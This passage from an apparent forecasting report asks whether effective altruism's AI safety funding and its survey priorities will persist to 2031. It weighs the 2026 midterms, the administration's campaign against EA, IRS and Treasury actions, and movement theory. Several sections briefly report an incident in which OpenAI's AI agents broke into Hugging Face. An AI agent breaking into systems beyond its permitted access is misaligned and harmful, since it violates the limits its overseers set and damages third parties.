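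Two agreements in September, one diplomatic and one corporate, are also signals. After Trump met Xi Jinping, Axios reported on 25 September that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI, and the American announcement included a channel for AI incidents. The channel could become a structure if officials use it routinely. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as "self-policing". Senior officials attacked EA by name that same month, so a company could gain access to the White House while the movement lost it.

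### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an early Associated Press count in which at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. WilmerHale's later count had Democrats ahead 256 to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few seats undecided.

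This is a structural change, because from January Democrats will choose the committee chairs, issue subpoenas and decide which bills get a hearing. But these powers are not enough to make law. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats need five Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, stresses that Trump keeps his veto.

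Commentators disagree about how much this will limit Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He argues that losing may lead Trump to change advisers, and that AI companies will soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president in 2028. According to National Law Review, many proposals may not pass before the 2028 elections. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes a recent post in which Trump called himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". Hashim's forecast requires Trump to abandon a position he has just restated, so a strong federal law in early 2027 looks less likely than not.

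Democrats can block a law much more easily than pass one. Trump's White House wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and a majority in either chamber can block that. The midterms' most dependable effect is therefore to protect the AI laws California and New York have already passed, at least from Congress.

Meyer and Minkoff's results are consistent with this. A larger Democratic advantage in the House predicted more civil rights protest a year later but no increase in federal spending, whereas a Democratic president predicted increases in both protest and spending. But Democrats held the House throughout the period studied, so the data can't show the effect of a change in House control.

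A political opening on AI may also favor causes other than preventing extinction. Voters passed more than 30 local measures against data centers, and according to National Law Review, children's online safety and controls on chip exports have the best chance in Congress. Groups worried about extinction could find committee hearings crowded with witnesses who mostly want something else.

### Updating Questions A and B

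The grants in Question A have not followed the political calendar. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled in 2025, the year Washington turned against AI safety, and it planned the larger increase of 2026 before anyone knew the midterm results. Its large commitments in August came a month after the break-in, but grants of that size were probably already in preparation. Three years of grants are too few to rule out a political effect, but the funder's stated reasons for expanding don't depend on who runs Congress.

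A political opening could increase or reduce grants, because it makes advocacy more tractable but would leave AI safety less neglected if it led to a law or government research budgets. The scoring rules may also use totals that exclude policy grants. If Coefficient Giving moved money from laboratories to lobbying, the total could then fall even though its commitment to AI safety had not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the midterms raised the chance of a strong federal law by the end of 2028 from 10 to 30 percent. A forecaster who gives Question A a 50 percent chance without the law and 60 percent with it should move from 51 to 53 percent. One who thinks the law would lower the chance to 45 percent, because funders would feel less needed, should move from 49.5 to 48.5 percent. Tripling the chance of the law changes the forecast by only a point or two, and the forecaster may not know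 in which direction.

Signals deserve even less weight because they fade. If a signal's effect on donors halved each year, about 3 percent would remain after five years. Even the structural changes may not last until 2031, since Americans will elect a president in 2028 and a new House twice before then. But most of the senators who won in 2026 will serve until January 2033.

The answer to Question B, the share of EA Survey respondents who give AI the top rating, depends on what respondents believe. The Bletchley summit, SB 1047 and most of ChatGPT's rise came between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. Yet AI's average rating in 2024 was no higher than global poverty's, so two years of increased attention to AI had done little to separate the two leading causes. Effective altruists had worried about AI long before politicians did, so they learned less from a summit than the public did.

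The break-in might matter more, because it gave them new evidence about how AI agents behave. If Rethink Priorities keeps to its two-year schedule, the 2026 survey will be the first chance to check. With samples as large as in 2024, a change of up to about three percentage points could easily be due to chance. A larger rise would justify raising the forecast for Question B, but the forecaster should wait for that result, because news coverage of the break-in doesn't measure what the survey measures.

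## Estimating the effect of organized opposition and government hostility

Democrats will run Congress from January, but President Trump will control the tax authorities, the Justice Department and the Pentagon until January 2029. In September 2026 his officials began a campaign against effective altruism by name. Investors in AI had already put more than $100 million into fighting the kind of regulation many effective altruists want. So far the opposition consists mainly of speeches, posts and campaign money. A forecaster has to judge how likely it is to escalate, and whether it could reduce AI grants or change opinion inside EA by 2031.

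### Why AI safety acquired organized opponents

A countermovement is organized mobilization against another movement's aims. David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg's *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996) argues that one is likely to form when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some people's interests, and opponents can find powerful allies.

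Meyer and Staggenborg expected countermovements to form when a movement shows signs of success but has not won decisively, because opponents have little reason to fight a hopeless cause and little to win back after a decisive defeat. AI safety was in this position by September 2026. Several states had passed AI laws, but Congress had passed no AI safety legislation. The Hugging Face break-in had also alarmed senators from both parties. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* reports that, on the same day, Republican Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI and Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. That week Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI".

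AI companies and their shareholders would lose money if AI development slowed. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) says the administration also feared losing ground to China and bringing down a stock market lifted by AI shares.

Opponents also had powerful allies, including Trump and technology executives. Curi and Caputo name Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as chief executives trying to promote a more positive message about AI (*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

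All three conditions hold, but they explain why a countermovement forms, not how much damage it does. Meyer and Staggenborg's account of which countermovements last is more useful. They thought opposition was more likely to persist if opponents could present the dispute as part of a larger conflict of values. An argument about whether effective altruists love their country can't end in a compromise the way an argument about testing requirements for AI models can.

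### From manifestos to campaign money

The first opponents were mostly writers and investors. Effective accelerationists, whose name is a play on "effective altruism", argued online that people should develop AI as fast as possible. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which treats existential risk as one of the ideas holding technology back and argues that slowing AI would cost lives. When OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman a month later, this camp had its first chance to declare EA finished.

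In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. By the end of the year it had raised about $125 million. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces most of the funding of another committee, the Jobs and Democracy PAC, to Public First. If that is right, much of the campaign money on the safety side came from an AI company rather than EA's usual grantmakers.

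Leading the Future supported candidates of both parties, so the Democratic victory in November does not show which side spent more effectively. The group could have won many of its races while losing the argument over AI, or the reverse. To measure its influence, a researcher would have to compare the races it entered with similar ones it ignored, and then check whether the winners voted differently on AI.

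Organized opposition hardly matters for Question A. Super PACs can make a federal AI law less likely, but even tripling the chance of such a law moved the forecast for grants by only a point or two. Coefficient Giving has far more money than Leading the Future, but the two sums can't be compared directly because American charities may not campaign for or against candidates.

### The campaign of September 2026

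The campaign against EA began after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several heads of AI companies then called for slower development. Trump called the danger a hoax. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes him predicting that the people behind the warnings would turn out to be working for others who did not have America's best interests at heart.

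Trump administration officials publicly criticized effective altruism and the push for AI safety. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, as Scribner reported. David Sacks used the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". By 17 September, the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy, according to Gold (2026) in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. The New York Post called EA a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

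A memo attacking EA then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo found that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, though press reports often call it a White House memo. The adviser accuses EA of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. The memo is good evidence of what Trump's allies wanted him to think, but it announced no policy.

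Private investigators supplied diagrams and family trees. A conservative researcher who writes as DataRepublican announced a map of the EA network, which she called her biggest project yet. The Stanford Review alleged a "premeditated effort" to use the Hugging Face break-in, an open letter from 1,300 AI company employees and Coxon's resignation to build support for a slowdown. Its evidence is mostly shared funders, past jobs and events that happened close together.

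These facts are weak evidence of a plot. Coefficient Giving pays for so much AI safety work that almost any two groups in the field will share a funder, whether or not they coordinate. Legislators and researchers would also have reacted to the break-in within days even if nobody had organized them. Two nonprofits did openly help organize the employees' letter, but such coordination is normal for a movement. The investigations are better evidence about the opposition, which by late September had people willing to spend weeks reading grant databases and old forum accounts.

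### The critics' argument and the replies

The insults come with a serious objection. DataRepublican argues that effective altruists multiply the probability of extinction by a practically infinite loss, so that any probability above zero justifies almost any measure, including central control of AI. She replies that nobody can calculate the value of the distant future, and cites Friedrich Hayek's warning against planners who think they can. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made a similar point when he compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. According to Yáñez-Richards's report, he objected that in both, a small enlightened group claims the right to restrict everyone else for their own good.

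As with The Economist's similar complaint, a lot depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone. A one-in-a-million chance that it kills all eight billion people alive today amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and someone would need to count future generations to put it ahead of malaria. At 5 percent the figure is 400 million, and the argument doesn't need future generations. Many people in AI safety believe the risk is closer to 5 percent. They may be wrong, but critics need to show that the estimate is too high, and Hayek's point about the distant future doesn't show that. His point is also a reason to doubt confident claims that a slowdown would do more harm than good.

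Peter Singer, whose 1972 argument inspired the movement, at first thought the Pentagon's slogan was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he asks how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency can oppose effectiveness. He points out that, according to GiveWell, donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, which it estimates will save over 340,000 lives. He also notes that Alan Turing worried in the 1950s, long before EA existed, about machines overtaking their makers.

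Singer's figures are a good answer to anyone who thinks EA cares only about shrimp welfare and AI. They will not persuade nationalists, because effective altruists do value foreigners' lives as much as citizens', and most of the lives GiveWell counts are African.

The movement's own leaders have been milder. Zachary Robinson told AFP that EA's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the movement could explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA has no leader or spokesperson but admitted to AFP that "sometimes the story doesn't get told", according to the Khaleej Times.

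### What the government has done, and to whom

Repression makes it harder and riskier to belong to, fund or work for a movement. A hostile slogan from the Pentagon can have a small effect of this kind, such as making a federal employee nervous about attending a conference. Audits, subpoenas and prosecutions have a much larger effect, and the administration has used them against other groups.

The main instrument is National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which Trump signed in September 2025 after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. It orders the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to make sure that no tax-exempt body finances political violence. The free speech group FIRE points out that it also lists beliefs officials should treat as signs of such violence, including "anti-Americanism", "anti-capitalism" and "anti-Christianity". In December 2025 Attorney General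 Pam Bondi issued a directive to carry out the memorandum. Mondaq's *Knock-Knock*, by a retired IRS fraud lawyer, advised charities to prepare their records for a possible criminal investigation.

In November 2026 the New York Times described part of an internal IRS memo on this work. Between March and July, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Peek at What We Still Don’t Know*, the agency opened at least four criminal investigations, referred at least four tax-exempt groups for possible audit, and assigned officials to nine grand juries. Much of the effort concerned protests at an immigration detention center in Newark. The pages the newspaper saw do not identify the subjects or give the investigations' current status, according to Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026). EA organizations are unlikely to be among the subjects, because the memo covers months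 before the campaign against EA began and the task force focused mostly on street protest.

Treasury officials were also reported in August to be drafting a "blueprint" for revoking tax exemptions. The report, which two senators quote in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), named groups including the Southern Poverty Law Center, the Council on American-Islamic Relations (a Muslim civil rights group), and George Soros's foundations. The senators cited section 7217 of the tax code, which forbids senior executive officials to request an audit of a particular taxpayer. Violations are punishable by up to five years in prison.

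On 22 September, two Republican House chairmen sent a letter asking the Treasury and the IRS to investigate whether nonprofits tied to Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire in Shanghai, had paid for opposition to American data centers, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). RedState is a partisan outlet, and the accusations are the chairmen's. The letter is still the closest any formal step has come to AI advocacy, and it matters to a forecaster because the chairmen present opposition to AI infrastructure as a possible reason to examine a charity's tax status.

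| Measure | Date | Reported targets | EA movement organization named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label | February 2026 | Anthropic | No, but the company has EA ties |
| IRS work under NSPM-7 | March–July 2026 | Protesters and unidentified groups | Not known |
| Treasury "blueprint" | August 2026 | Soros' foundations and others on the left | No |
| House chairmen's letter | September 2026 | The Singham network | No |
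| Possible executive order on nonprofits | Reported November 2026 | Undecided or undisclosed | Not known |

By early December, no public report had identified CEA, Coefficient Giving, EA Funds or Giving What We Can as the subject of a federal audit, subpoena or criminal investigation. Encode, an AI policy group with donors close to EA, received a subpoena in 2025, but it came from OpenAI's lawyers in the company's dispute with Elon Musk.

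The government has gone furthest against Anthropic. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The label was meant to keep Anthropic out of military contracts. Hegseth blamed effective altruism for what he called "sanctimonious rhetoric" (quoted in Forlini). Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The contract dispute would probably have happened without EA, so it is unclear whether this counts as repression of the movement, but it shows that officials will use EA to justify penalties.

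The possible executive order is the most dangerous item in the table. On 6 November the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were considering using section 501(p) of the tax code to label some nonprofits as having terrorist ties. Common Dreams' *Trump Weighing Executive Order to Label Disliked Nonprofits as ‘Terrorist’ Groups* explains that the label would suspend a group's tax exemption immediately, without the usual investigation and appeals, and that the group could not contest the suspension in a tax case. *Trump Eyes an Executive Order to Brand Nonprofits as Terrorist Organizations* (Executive Watch, 2026) calls the provision untested. UA.News' *US considers order against nonprofits* reports that a White House spokesperson called talk of an order speculative, and The New Republic's *Trump Plans to Accuse Nonprofits of Having Terrorist Ties* says Trump may still drop the idea.

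It would be absurd to accuse an organization that runs conferences about malaria and machine learning of terrorism, but the language used against EA in September overlaps with the beliefs listed in NSPM-7. The memo's author cast EA as opposed to families and citizens, the Pentagon cast it as opposed to Americanism, and DataRepublican accused effective altruists of "spiritual rebellion" against God. Anyone in the administration who wanted a pretext could use some of this wording.

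### Does hostility shrink movements or strengthen them?

In a 2007 review of the field, Christian Davenport concluded that governments reliably respond to dissent with repression, but that repression has no consistent effect on dissent. Depending on the study, repression reduced protest, increased it, did both at different times, or made no difference.

Mark Lichbach argued in 1987 that consistent government policies reduce dissent, while alternating between repression and concessions encourages it. He also expected that if the state punished only some forms of dissent, people would switch to others. By this reasoning, the administration's behaviour towards AI safety is poorly suited to suppressing it, because Trump signed an accord on AI controls with six companies, including Anthropic, in the same month that his officials denounced the people who had asked for controls.

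In a study of opponents of nuclear power in West Germany, published in 1990, Karl-Dieter Opp and Wolfgang Roehl found that repression discouraged protest directly by making it riskier. It could also encourage protest indirectly when people considered the repression unjust and belonged to groups that rewarded them for standing firm. The strength of a movement's networks therefore matters. Effective altruists have many friends and colleagues in the movement, but many of them avoid its name, which makes it harder for anyone to stand firm in public.

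Most of this research is about protest, but EA's commitment to AI safety consists of grants and jobs. Jennifer Earl's *Tanks, Tear Gas, and Taxes* (2003) is more relevant because it distinguishes coercion, such as arrests and violence, from channelling, in which authorities use rules and money to steer groups into safer activities. Tax exemption is a standard example, because a charity that wants to keep it must limit its lobbying and stay out of elections. The threat of losing the exemption could make AI safety groups drop policy work and keep doing research, without reducing the total that funders give.

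In 1956 Alabama obtained a court order that stopped the NAACP from operating in the state, and demanded its membership lists, which would have exposed its members. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the NAACP could keep the lists secret, but it could not work in Alabama again until 1964. Aldon Morris, in *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984), reports that the NAACP's membership across the South fell from about 128,000 in 1955 to about 80,000 in 1957. Black ministers and other activists meanwhile built new local organizations, including one in Birmingham that Fred Shuttlesworth founded within days of the Alabama order.

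Those new organizations were often more militant than the NAACP, so repression arguably strengthened the movement even as it shrank the movement's largest organization. If EA followed the same pattern, AI safety work would survive an attack on Coefficient Giving, but the answer to Question A would still be no, because that question counts only grants from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds.

Opposition from private groups is less damaging and often helps both sides raise money. When the Supreme Court let states restrict abortion further in 1989, membership of pro-choice organizations rose sharply. Meyer similarly found that the anti-nuclear movement reached the most people when the government was most hostile.

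### Donors' exposure

A government accusation can cut off an organization's donations before any court ruling. A quarter of individual giving in the United States goes through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends grants, according to Simani (2026), in *Wall Street's Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities*. After the Justice Department charged the Southern Poverty Law Center with fraud, which the center denies, sponsors made it ineligible for donations. A former general counsel of one large sponsor told Simani that sponsors do this to protect their brands.

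Coefficient Giving is less exposed to government hostility than most charities, because Tuna and Moskovitz have their own foundation. New donors may be more cautious. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties a possible $40 billion a year in future giving to the listings of two AI companies. Anyone whose fortune is in Anthropic shares has reason to avoid provoking a government that can take contracts away from the company. Anthropic still listed in November despite the hostility, and investors knew about it when they bought shares.

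The base rate from JWS's five movements leaves out movements that states destroyed, so a forecaster who uses it has to lower it to account for this risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of government action that still hampers Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking in 2031, and that such action would lower the chance of a yes on Question A from 50 to 20 percent. The forecast then falls from 50 to 47 percent. With a 30 percent chance of such action, it would fall to 41 percent.

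The lower figure is more reasonable for now. Trump leaves office two years before 2031, and his successor could restore an exemption. Senator Ron Wyden, who signed the letter about the Treasury's blueprint, and Representative Richard Neal take over the tax committees in January, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval*. They can make officials testify about an investigation, but they cannot stop one. However, Stephen Miller, the chief architect of NSPM-7, has become White House chief of staff. A confirmed audit or subpoena of an EA grantmaker would justify raising the estimate towards 30 percent, and an executive order naming one would justify raising it well above that, but another hostile speech should not change it.

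### Hiding the label

The sociologist Myra Marx Ferree used the term "soft repression" in 2004 for ridicule, stigma and silencing, which discourage people from identifying with a cause without using force. The jokes about shrimp are a clear case of ridicule. EA was vulnerable to stigma before the jokes started, because so many members had called themselves "adjacent" since FTX.

Anthropic's leaders have gone furthest in avoiding the label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the terminology, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Both statements came before the 2026 campaign, so it cannot have caused them, but it does give others a new reason to avoid the label. The Stanford Review used a person's 2015 EA Forum account and 2016 conference talk as evidence against the organization that person now leads. A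 student who hopes to work in government will notice that posting under a real name can have consequences ten years later.

Concealing ties to EA does little harm to AI safety grants, because people can do the same research under a different description. It could do more harm to the EA Survey, which already risks losing respondents who take AI safety jobs. Those respondents have the most to lose from an association with EA, because the administration objects to EA over AI.

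### Recruitment through publicity

Hostile coverage also makes people aware of a movement. Robinson said the scrutiny was a chance to open up, because people "are curious to learn about us now". Attendance at EA Global in New York encouraged him, but the conference took place in mid-October, only a month after the attacks began, and some attendees had probably decided to go before the attacks.

The attacks have not made the public less worried about AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that this worry seemed to have grown since the administration's campaign began. The break-in and Coxon's resignation could easily explain the rise. Agreeing with EA about AI also doesn't make someone want to join it, particularly if they first hear it described as a cult.

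New members would matter more for Question B than for Question A, because a few thousand students could shift the survey results but could not replace a billionaire's funding. Suppose newcomers were a fifth of respondents and everyone else stayed at the 2024 level, when 35 percent gave AI the top rating. The overall share would rise to 38 percent if half of the newcomers gave AI the top rating, and fall to 33 percent if only a quarter did. The first case seems more likely for people who discover EA through a fight over AI, though less engaged members have tended to favour other causes. The EA Survey asks respondents how they first heard of the movement, so Rethink Priorities could check this by comparing those who joined after September 2026 with those who joined earlier.

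## Allowing for success, mainstreaming and co-optation

Effective altruism could also cut its AI safety grants because governments and companies had taken over the work. But if those institutions adopted only the movement's language, supporters might relax while the danger stayed the same. Success, mainstreaming and co-optation are easy to confuse from outside because in all three, officials repeat the movement's warnings, some of its leaders take official jobs, and its supporters become less active.

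### Gamson's two tests

Gamson's two tests of a challenging group, acceptance by its opponents and new advantages for the people it represents, offer a way to tell these endings apart. Together they give four outcomes:

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **No acceptance** | Preemption | Collapse |

A government co-opts a group when it invites the group's leaders to meetings but changes nothing, and preempts the group when it passes the law they wanted but refuses to deal with them. Mainstreaming is a full response if the institutions that adopt a movement's goals also recognize the movement, and preemption if they don't. Fuller reports that 49 percent of the groups Gamson studied won most or all of the advantages they sought.

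In a 1999 chapter of Giugni's *How Social Movements Matter*, Edwin Amenta and Michael Young objected that Gamson measured new advantages against a group's own program. The Townsend Movement, which had about a million members in 1936, demanded $200 a month for every American aged 60 or over. It never got this, so it failed Gamson's test. But Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, and if the movement helped bring that about, it was one of the most influential in American history. Amenta and Young would instead count collective goods, meaning benefits that reach people whether or not they took part.

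Their standard suits AI safety, where the collective good is a lower chance of catastrophe. It also excludes gains that go only to activists. A law requiring AI companies to hire outside evaluators would bring work to METR and Redwood Research even if it made nobody safer, and that work alone would not count as success. But nobody can observe the chance of a catastrophe, so a forecaster has to use substitutes such as binding rules and withheld model releases.

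*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reports that researchers now seldom test whether governments accept challengers, because democratic governments recognize most of them anyway. Researchers prefer to ask whether challengers gain government positions. Acceptance is still worth checking for effective altruism, since the Trump administration pointedly refuses to recognize the movement.

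### Why winning empties a movement

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs argued that public attention to domestic problems follows a cycle that has little to do with how bad the problems are. At first only experts and advocates notice the problem. A period of alarm and enthusiasm follows, often after a crisis, and lasts until people realize what a solution would cost. Interest then gradually declines, and the issue ends up in "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (Downs, quoted in Cahn).

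In this scheme, AI risk was in the alarmed stage in autumn 2026, and the argument about costs had begun with the administration's warnings about China and the stock market. Downs let the length of each stage vary, so a forecaster can't use the cycle to predict whether interest will have faded by 2031. More usefully, Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) adds that organizational activity peaks during or just after the period of greatest public concern. If concern about AI peaked in 2027, new organizations would tend to appear around then, and some would still be at work in 2031, after most people had stopped thinking about the subject.

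Gupta (2015) reviews studies that test Downs's claims, and critics of the cycle have pointed out that new institutions can sustain attention. In *How to Save the World*, David Meyer objects that explanations based on boredom overlook what governments do. He thinks people stop mobilizing when officials appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it, because protest then seems less urgent but is no easier to organize.

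Movement leaders also move into established institutions. Meyer and Laschever's *Social Movements and the Institutionalization of Dissent in America* lists five ways American institutions absorb a movement: they take in its people, adopt its ideas, pass laws, create new government bodies, and formally recognize its organizations. Each can be a real gain, but it also gives supporters a reason to think somebody else is dealing with the problem.

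### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is the closest precedent for officials absorbing a demand about catastrophic risk. Its supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to civilresistance.info's *David S. Meyer*, they won some support in Congress, organized a mass lobby in Washington, demonstrated around the country in 1983 and campaigned in elections.

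In Meyer's account, movements against nuclear weapons grow when experts who are losing an argument inside government turn to the public for help. Early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, officials spoke of being able to "prevail" in a nuclear war, and arms control had stalled. Under pressure from the freeze movement, Reagan called nuclear war unwinnable, and his administration returned to arms control. This shift made it much harder to hold together a coalition united around a simple demand. The movement declined while military spending was still rising and NATO was placing new nuclear weapons in Europe.

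A coder applying Gamson's tests at that point would probably have classified the movement as co-opted. But Meyer argues that the return to arms control gave Mikhail Gorbachev the leverage to continue the reforms that eventually ended the Cold War, and the great powers' arsenals shrank substantially in the following decades. The movement looks co-opted if judged after a few years, but influential after fifteen. The causal chain is long, and Gorbachev had other reasons for his reforms, but the case suggests that a verdict on AI safety in 2031 could be premature.

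Meyer's earlier example is less encouraging. In 1963, after a large international campaign against nuclear testing, governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. Testing continued underground, and the number of tests rose. He concludes that arms control has partly protected the arms race from its opponents. Safety testing of AI models could work the same way if passing a test became the standard answer to calls for slower development.

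The problem remained after people lost interest. About 12,000 nuclear weapons still exist, but photographs of an August 2023 march to a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, seem to show no more than a couple of dozen activists.

The freeze is a poor guide to AI safety funding because it depended on mass support, while AI safety grants depend on a few donors who can keep giving without public enthusiasm. The larger peace groups of the late 1980s spent more even as their membership fell, so a demobilized movement can still have money, at least for a few years.

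### How far concern about AI has spread

Sixty-three percent of Americans told Politico's pollsters that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. They include people who are terrified and people who have barely thought about it, and agreeing with a pollster takes no commitment. Politicians need to know whether anyone would change their vote over AI, and this answer doesn't show that.

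That matters because Paul Burstein argues, also in Giugni's volume, that elected officials have to follow the majority when its wishes are clear and strongly felt, so organized groups have the most direct influence on issues the public ignores. He adds that these groups keep considerable influence over how agencies and courts apply a law, especially a new and vaguely worded one. If Burstein is right, effective altruists will have less influence on whether Congress regulates AI as more voters care about it, but their expertise could matter a great deal once officials have to decide what counts as a safety test.

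Insiders have also spoken up. In July 2026, 1,300 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation post that drew more than 100 million views, according to The Standard. Four days after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to his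 own company's delay of a model and implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

| Development | Acceptance of the movement? | New advantages by December 2026? | Closest outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public concern in polls | Of its worry, not of EA | None directly | Too early to say |
| Government AI institutes | Of some safety groups, as partners | Some lasting capacity to test models | Weak full response |
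| *Pacing the Frontier* | Signatories spoke as employees | None directly | Too early to say |
| Coxon's resignation | A huge audience for one person | None directly | Too early to say |
| Amodei's essay and the replies | Yes, from some company heads | A promise of evaluators | Co-optation unless companies keep the promise |
| OpenAI's canceled release | Not clear | Yes, one model withheld | Preemption |

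The last row refers to 28 September, when OpenAI dropped plans to release its latest model because it had appeared too dangerous in testing, according to The Economist's leader in the Hindustan Times. This is the most concrete gain in the table, since a company gave up a product, but it is hard to credit to effective altruists. Amenta and Young warn that whatever causes a challenge may also cause the result the challengers wanted, and OpenAI had its own reasons for caution after its agents broke into Hugging Face two months earlier.

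The White House accord on AI shows how the tests can give different results. If the accord led to real controls, the outcome would be preemption, because the administration was denouncing effective altruism when it signed. Without such controls, it would be closer to what Amenta, Caren and colleagues call a symbolic benefit, which officials provide mainly to reassure voters.

### Did the laboratories absorb the movement?

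Gamson assumed that a challenger and its opponent were separate, but effective altruism and Anthropic are not, even though the company's leaders now avoid the effective altruist label. Effective altruists helped start the company, Bankman-Fried was an early investor, and Karnofsky was once Dario Amodei's roommate.

On the co-optation reading, effective altruists went into the industry to restrain it and ended up building what they feared. The Economist's leader concedes much of this. Coxon's resignation also fits, because he had worked inside the company that was supposed to be careful. The New Republic goes further, arguing that effective altruism attracted technology billionaires because it offered them a moral justification for amassing wealth and power, though it allows that this is not true of everyone in EA. But if the movement served the rich from the beginning, "co-optation" is the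 wrong word, because the movement never had much independence to lose.

On the opposite reading, effective altruists gained influence they could never have had as outsiders. People who share their worries run one of the leading laboratories and work at others. The Economist's editorial treats the administration's attacks as a sign of the movement's influence.

Actions that go against a company's interests are the best evidence for choosing between these readings. Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon is strong evidence because it put military contracts at risk. Amodei's call for a slower industry is weaker evidence because a company near the front may benefit if everyone slows down together. His unilateral commitment to outside evaluators falls in between, and would be much stronger evidence if the evaluators could publish their findings or delay a release.

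So far the evidence suggests that effective altruists have influenced how some laboratories behave but have had little success in slowing the field. The case for influence would be stronger if a laboratory held back a model for safety reasons and lost customers to competitors that released theirs. If evaluators arrived but their work never changed a release, the co-optation reading would look right.

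### What Anthropic's shareholders may give

The main promise so far is the founders' revocable pledge, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The Economist expects effective altruists to direct billions to their causes as AI makes more of them rich, but it doesn't estimate how many billions. Stan's figure of $40 billion a year, which covers two AI companies, is more than a third of the founders' whole pledge, so it must rely on other shareholders or on much higher share prices.

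American private foundations have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be $5.6 billion on $112 billion. If a fifth of that went to AI safety, it would be $1.1 billion a year, about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026. If only a twentieth did, and the shares lost half their value, it would be $140 million. Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout, so if donors used them, the figure for 2031 could also be close to zero. The middle of this rough range is more plausible than either end, but nobody outside the founders' circle has much basis for choosing a number within it.

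Money from the founders' own foundations wouldn't count toward Question A. It could also lower the total that does count, because Coefficient Giving would then have less reason to fund the same groups.

### If AI safety stops being neglected

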